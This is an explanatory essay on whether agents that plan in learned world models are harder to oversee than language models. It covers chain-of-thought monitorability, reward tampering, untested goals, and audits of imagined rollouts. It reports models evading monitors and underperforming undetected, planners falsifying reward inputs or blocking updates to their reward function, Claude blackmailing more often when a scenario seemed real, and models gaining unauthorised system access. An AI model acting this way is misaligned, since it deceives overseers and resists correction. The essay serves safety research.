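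Their agent was an ordinary language model that didn't plan with the guardrail's predictions. Developers can therefore add a separate predictor to an agent trained by reward, so the benefits of checking actions in advance aren't by themselves a reason to build agents around world models. A planner has an advantage only if its own model reveals more about its next actions than an outside predictor could. MuZero and Dreamer suggest this depends on how much the agent relies on its model when it acts.

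## Whether agents that plan in a learned model are harder to oversee

A world model makes an agent easier to oversee only if people can read its predictions. Most of the planners described so far compare possible futures as vectors of numbers, whereas a language model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. Critics also worry that an agent with a world model might plan to influence its own reward, reach its goals by means that nobody has tested, or learn from events that never happened. Language models trained by reward have some version of each problem, so the comparison depends on which design makes each one worse.

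### Reasoning in text and in vectors

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working on a task. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag a suspicious plan. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls this a new but fragile opportunity. Rewarding only the final result puts no direct pressure on the chain of thought to look harmless, and models that exploited flaws in their reward have openly written things like "Let's hack".

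The argument that a language model's reasoning will appear in its text depends on how a transformer works. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only if the model writes a token and reads it back. A network with 60 layers could therefore take at most about 60 dependent steps before writing a token. Longer reasoning has to use the text as working memory, and people can usually follow it because the model learned to write from human language.

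Language models need to write out their reasoning only on hard tasks. They often do so on easier ones too, but Korbak and colleagues consider this a less robust basis for monitoring. Deleting a backup takes little reasoning, so an agent could do it without writing anything incriminating.

*V-JEPA 2* can be used to plan in latent states. It represents each predicted state with about 360,000 numbers, and a planner may compute thousands of states before a single movement. Engineers can save all these states but can't read them. Tran (2026), in *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models*, calls JEPA systems inherently opaque. When one fails, she writes, investigators can examine only the consequence because there is no intermediate output. She adds that developers designed most existing safety tests for systems whose outputs and reasoning people can read.

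Nabla, a healthcare company working with LeCun's AMI Labs, takes the opposite view. Tran reports the company's claim that such systems reason over an explicit internal state and would give regulators a clear audit trail. An engineer could trace which numbers in that state led to which action, but a regulator would also need to know what the numbers stand for.

### How much the written record shows

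Chains of thought have become less informative in some of the newest language models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) sets out five conditions for monitoring them. The model must need its chain of thought for complex reasoning, people must be able to read it, and it must reflect the computation behind the answer. The monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and do so better than one that sees only the agent's actions.

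Researchers need several tests to find out whether the text reflects the computation, because it can fail to do so in different ways:

| Problem | Test |
| --- | --- |
| The model settles on an answer, then writes a justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions it |
| The model needs the extra tokens, but the words don't describe its computation | Alter the reasoning, and see whether performance falls as expected |
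| The model encodes information in its choice of words | Paraphrase the reasoning, and see whether performance falls |

Even a model that appears faithful on such tests can be hard to monitor if it leaves out key factors, as *Lie to Me* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research.

OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of hidden codes and concluded that the risk may largely affect tasks that need little reasoning. But Davies and Bearman point out that Astra can also complete many more tasks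 without any chain of thought. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports a similar change in Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2.

OpenAI's findings come largely from tests in which people told the model to evade monitors. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is encouraging, but a lower count is harder to interpret when the model has also become better at avoiding detection.

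Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) found that training directly for monitorability improved it, including in models where it had degraded. It is unclear whether the gains survive further training. The model could also learn to score well on the measurement without becoming easier to monitor. For this reason, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) recommends against using its own scores as a training objective.

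Language models may also come to reason more like latent planners. Davies and Bearman cite media reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers several times before writing a token. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. Looping 60 layers four times would allow about 240 dependent steps between tokens, so less of the reasoning would have to appear in text.

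### Making a planner's predictions readable

Some world models already make readable predictions. A language world model writes the server's expected reply, and a video model shows the expected scene. But readable predictions can still be wrong. Tran cites a benchmark of video models in which visual realism and physical understanding were essentially uncorrelated, so more realistic video could make physical errors harder to notice.

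How much an inspector can learn from a readable prediction depends on how the planner uses it. If the planner scores the predicted text itself, the text determines the score, so it can't be a justification written afterwards. In this respect it is better evidence than a chain of thought. But if the planner scores a latent state, and a separate decoder turns that state into a picture for the inspector, the picture may omit whatever affected the score.

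Researchers can also try to translate the latent states into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of a language model to do this. One describes a vector of the original model's activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the vector from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which encourages descriptions that preserve the vector's information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model recognised it was being tested but did not say so.

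The training doesn't explicitly reward descriptions for being truthful or easy to understand, so auditors have to check them in other ways. Anthropic's interpretability team says tools of this kind now underlie monitors the company runs in production. According to Lindsey, it does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

Translating a JEPA model would probably be harder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' translators start as copies of the model they explain, so they can already put much of what it represents into words. A JEPA model trained on video can't produce words, but researchers can connect it to a language model, and Tran reports that such combinations already answer questions about videos. Some of the content can therefore be translated, but no translator can recover a fact that the encoder has discarded.

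### Planning to influence the reward

Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse it using diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects. An agent that maximises reward has a reason to influence anything on a path from its action to the reward. If the server agent can edit the script that computes its reward, there are two such paths:

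command → disk space → reward

command → reward script → reward

A planner whose world model covers editing the script can compare that with doing its job. A policy-gradient agent would have to edit the script at least once in training before reward could reinforce the behaviour. The planner might find the plan without ever having tried it, so its developers might have no earlier incident to warn them.

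Everitt and colleagues' remedy is to have the planner judge predicted futures by its present reward function. The planner predicts what the server will be like, then applies today's scoring rule to it, regardless of what a modified script would return. Suppose that rule gives 1 for enough free space and 0 otherwise:

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score under the present reward function |
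| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear the cache | 0.8 on average | 0.8 |
| Make the script always return 1 | 1 | 0 |

Editing the script would leave the disk full, so the planner rejects that plan. This remedy suits model-based agents particularly well because an ordinary model-free agent learns from whatever reward it receives and doesn't predict outcomes that could be scored separately.

However, the remedy can give the agent a reason to resist correction. Suppose today's reward function counts only free space, and engineers plan to replace it tomorrow with one that also protects the backup. If the agent allows the change, it will clear the cache tomorrow, which is worth 0.8 under today's function. If it blocks the change, it will delete the backup, which is worth 1 under the same function, so it has a reason to block the change.

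Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as though it will keep following its current reward function even if engineers change it. It expects a score of 1 either way, so it gains nothing by blocking the change. But it also has no reason to keep the engineers' update system working if a task interferes with it.

An agent can also leave the script unchanged and falsify its input, for example by making the disk-usage command report free space that doesn't exist. If the current reward function uses that report, it will give the falsified result the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues propose basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the actual state. For the server, this requires a world model that distinguishes the disk from the report. Developers also need to be able to read the latent state well enough to identify which part represents the disk.

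*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward. In the paper's example, a box displays a number for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as a reward. The agent's experience fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.

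Suppose the box usually shows 0.6, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and 1,000 steps remain. A successful test would add 0.4 to the reward at each later step, so the test's expected benefit is about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. If the test failed, the agent would lose at most about one step's reward. Once the agent knew that the paper worked, it would have a reason to stop people from taking it away.

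The conclusion assumes that the agent can think of both hypotheses and test them with little effort, does not start with a strong bias towards the intended one, and can overcome people's resistance. Developers might avoid the problem by giving the agent a short planning horizon or having it imitate people. They could also score predicted states directly, as Everitt and colleagues suggest, instead of having the agent predict a reward signal.

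In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Alex Turner objected more broadly that reward in policy-gradient training changes which actions a network tends to take, but doesn't necessarily make the network aim to obtain reward. This is a reasonable defence of language models, but it doesn't apply to a planner that explicitly searches for the actions with the highest predicted reward.

Language models can reason about how their rewards arise even without a separate world model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model's chain of thought discusses how developers will grade or reward it. People can at least detect this reasoning when the model writes it down.

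### New goals and untested means

A planner can switch to a new goal without retraining, which is useful but makes past tests less informative. The world model with three facts about the server supports 256 pass/fail goals, so testing an agent on ten of them covers about 4%. Updating the model can also change how the planner reaches a goal. Once the model learns that a new command compresses old logs, the planner may start using that command for every goal that involves free space, although nobody has tested that use.

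Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who uses neuroscience to anticipate future AI, expects very capable agents to have this flexibility. In *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he describes the brain as using a form of model-based reinforcement learning. One learned system models the world and proposes thoughts and actions, another learns to evaluate them, and largely innate circuits supply the rewards, such as those for food or company. Such an agent could invent a plan and carry it out because it expected a good result, even if it had never been rewarded for that plan.

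In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes contrasts brain-like agents with language models. Pretraining on records of human behaviour directly gives a language model a tendency to act similarly. A brain-like agent would also learn to predict people, but it would copy them only if it expected the result to be rewarding. He therefore thinks the fairly humanlike behaviour of language models gives little reassurance about such agents. His argument is a forecast, since no system with these abilities exists, and MuZero and Dreamer are far more limited.

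LeCun is more confident about control. According to VentureBeat's *Three ways AI is learning to understand the physical world*, he told Newsweek that the design of JEPA-based systems leaves them unable to do anything except accomplish the goals people give them. In the title of a 2023 essay, Byrnes wrote that LeCun's 2022 design "has an unsolved technical alignment problem". The design relies on a fixed cost function, but Byrnes argues that nobody knows how to write one that would give a powerful agent goals people would endorse. In 2025, he made a similar objection to Silver and Sutton's proposal to correct the reward using users' feedback, arguing that a capable agent might learn to manipulate the users.

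On the server, a fixed cost function could penalise any predicted future without a folder named "backup". The planner could then delete the folder's contents and keep the empty folder. It would accomplish its goal, as LeCun promises, but the backup would be gone. The guarantee therefore depends on how well the cost function is written. Checking plans before execution would help if the inspector could see that the folder would be empty.

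Language models also use harmful means that their developers didn't intend. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations, after a faulty setup had left the models connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had internet access by design and took unauthorised actions online. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, but these cases still show that an agent doesn't need a separate planner to behave in ways its developers didn't anticipate.

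A good world model might also help an agent recognise tests. Tran cites an Anthropic experiment in which Claude blackmailed someone in 55.1% of the cases where it concluded the scenario was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it concluded it was a test. An agent that predicts its surroundings accurately might more easily notice when a simulated server behaves slightly wrongly. This is a plausible extension of the experiment's findings, which cover only text-based agents.

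### Learning from events that never happened

Suppose a Dreamer-like server agent starts deleting backups whenever two particular programs are running. An engineer might find no earlier case in the server's logs, because the agent learned to do this from imagined rollouts. Running one 16-step rollout, the length DreamerV3 uses, from each of a million recorded situations would produce 16 million imagined steps.

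The developers could store these rollouts and search them. In some ways this would be easier than investigating real experience, because the record could include every latent state, predicted reward and action probability. Or they could save only the starting state, the versions of the model and policy, and the random numbers, then regenerate a rollout when needed. To investigate the deletions, they could collect every imagined case in which those two programs were running and compare the predicted results with tests on a copy of the server.

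Auditing a world model's predictions would be most practical with a language world model, which makes them in text. The Qwen team's model had learned to pad its predictions with assurances of success, and people could recognise the fault because they could read the predictions. An auditor would first have to decode or translate latent rollouts.

Looking at decoded rollouts may not be enough either. Tran describes an attack on a driving world model that altered its spatial input data. The resulting videos looked normal but had missing or extra vehicles and misaligned lanes. Using them as training data reduced 3D object detection performance by about 4% and planning performance by roughly 20%. Auditors would therefore need to compare imagined events with real ones, as Long and colleagues did when they replayed an agent's simulated actions in the real game.

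Training by reward in a real environment avoids the false events that a learned model can generate, but it still teaches unwanted behaviour. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In one, an agent sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success. In another, an AI system bypassed human oversight of a physical manipulation task. Dharna and colleagues argue that using large pretrained models hasn't solved these problems and can make them worse.

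These cases don't show that agents with world models would cheat less. If the model correctly predicted that a loophole would earn a high reward, the agent could learn to use it during imagined rollouts. People auditing those rollouts might catch the loophole before the agent used it in reality, but only if they recognised it as one.

Language agents have more documented failures partly because far more people use them. World-model agents mostly play games or control robots in research, so a shorter list of incidents is weak evidence that they are safer. Companies also disclose little about their plans for world-model agents, as TechCrunch reported on 18 September 2026. According to Begeek's *World models* (2026), even the companies' partners and suppliers sometimes don't know exactly what they are working on.

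This secrecy applies more to products than to research. Researchers have published detailed accounts of systems such as *V-JEPA 2* and *RoboJEPA*, but outsiders can't assess a commercial agent from a paper about its architecture. They would need to know its objective, whether it keeps a record of rejected plans and how its developers test its predictions. Disclosure about language models is incomplete too. Davies and Bearman proposed one indicator for each of their five conditions and found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five. But each indicator has appeared in at least one company's disclosures, and OpenAI's own testing alerted outsiders to the decline in Astra's monitorability.
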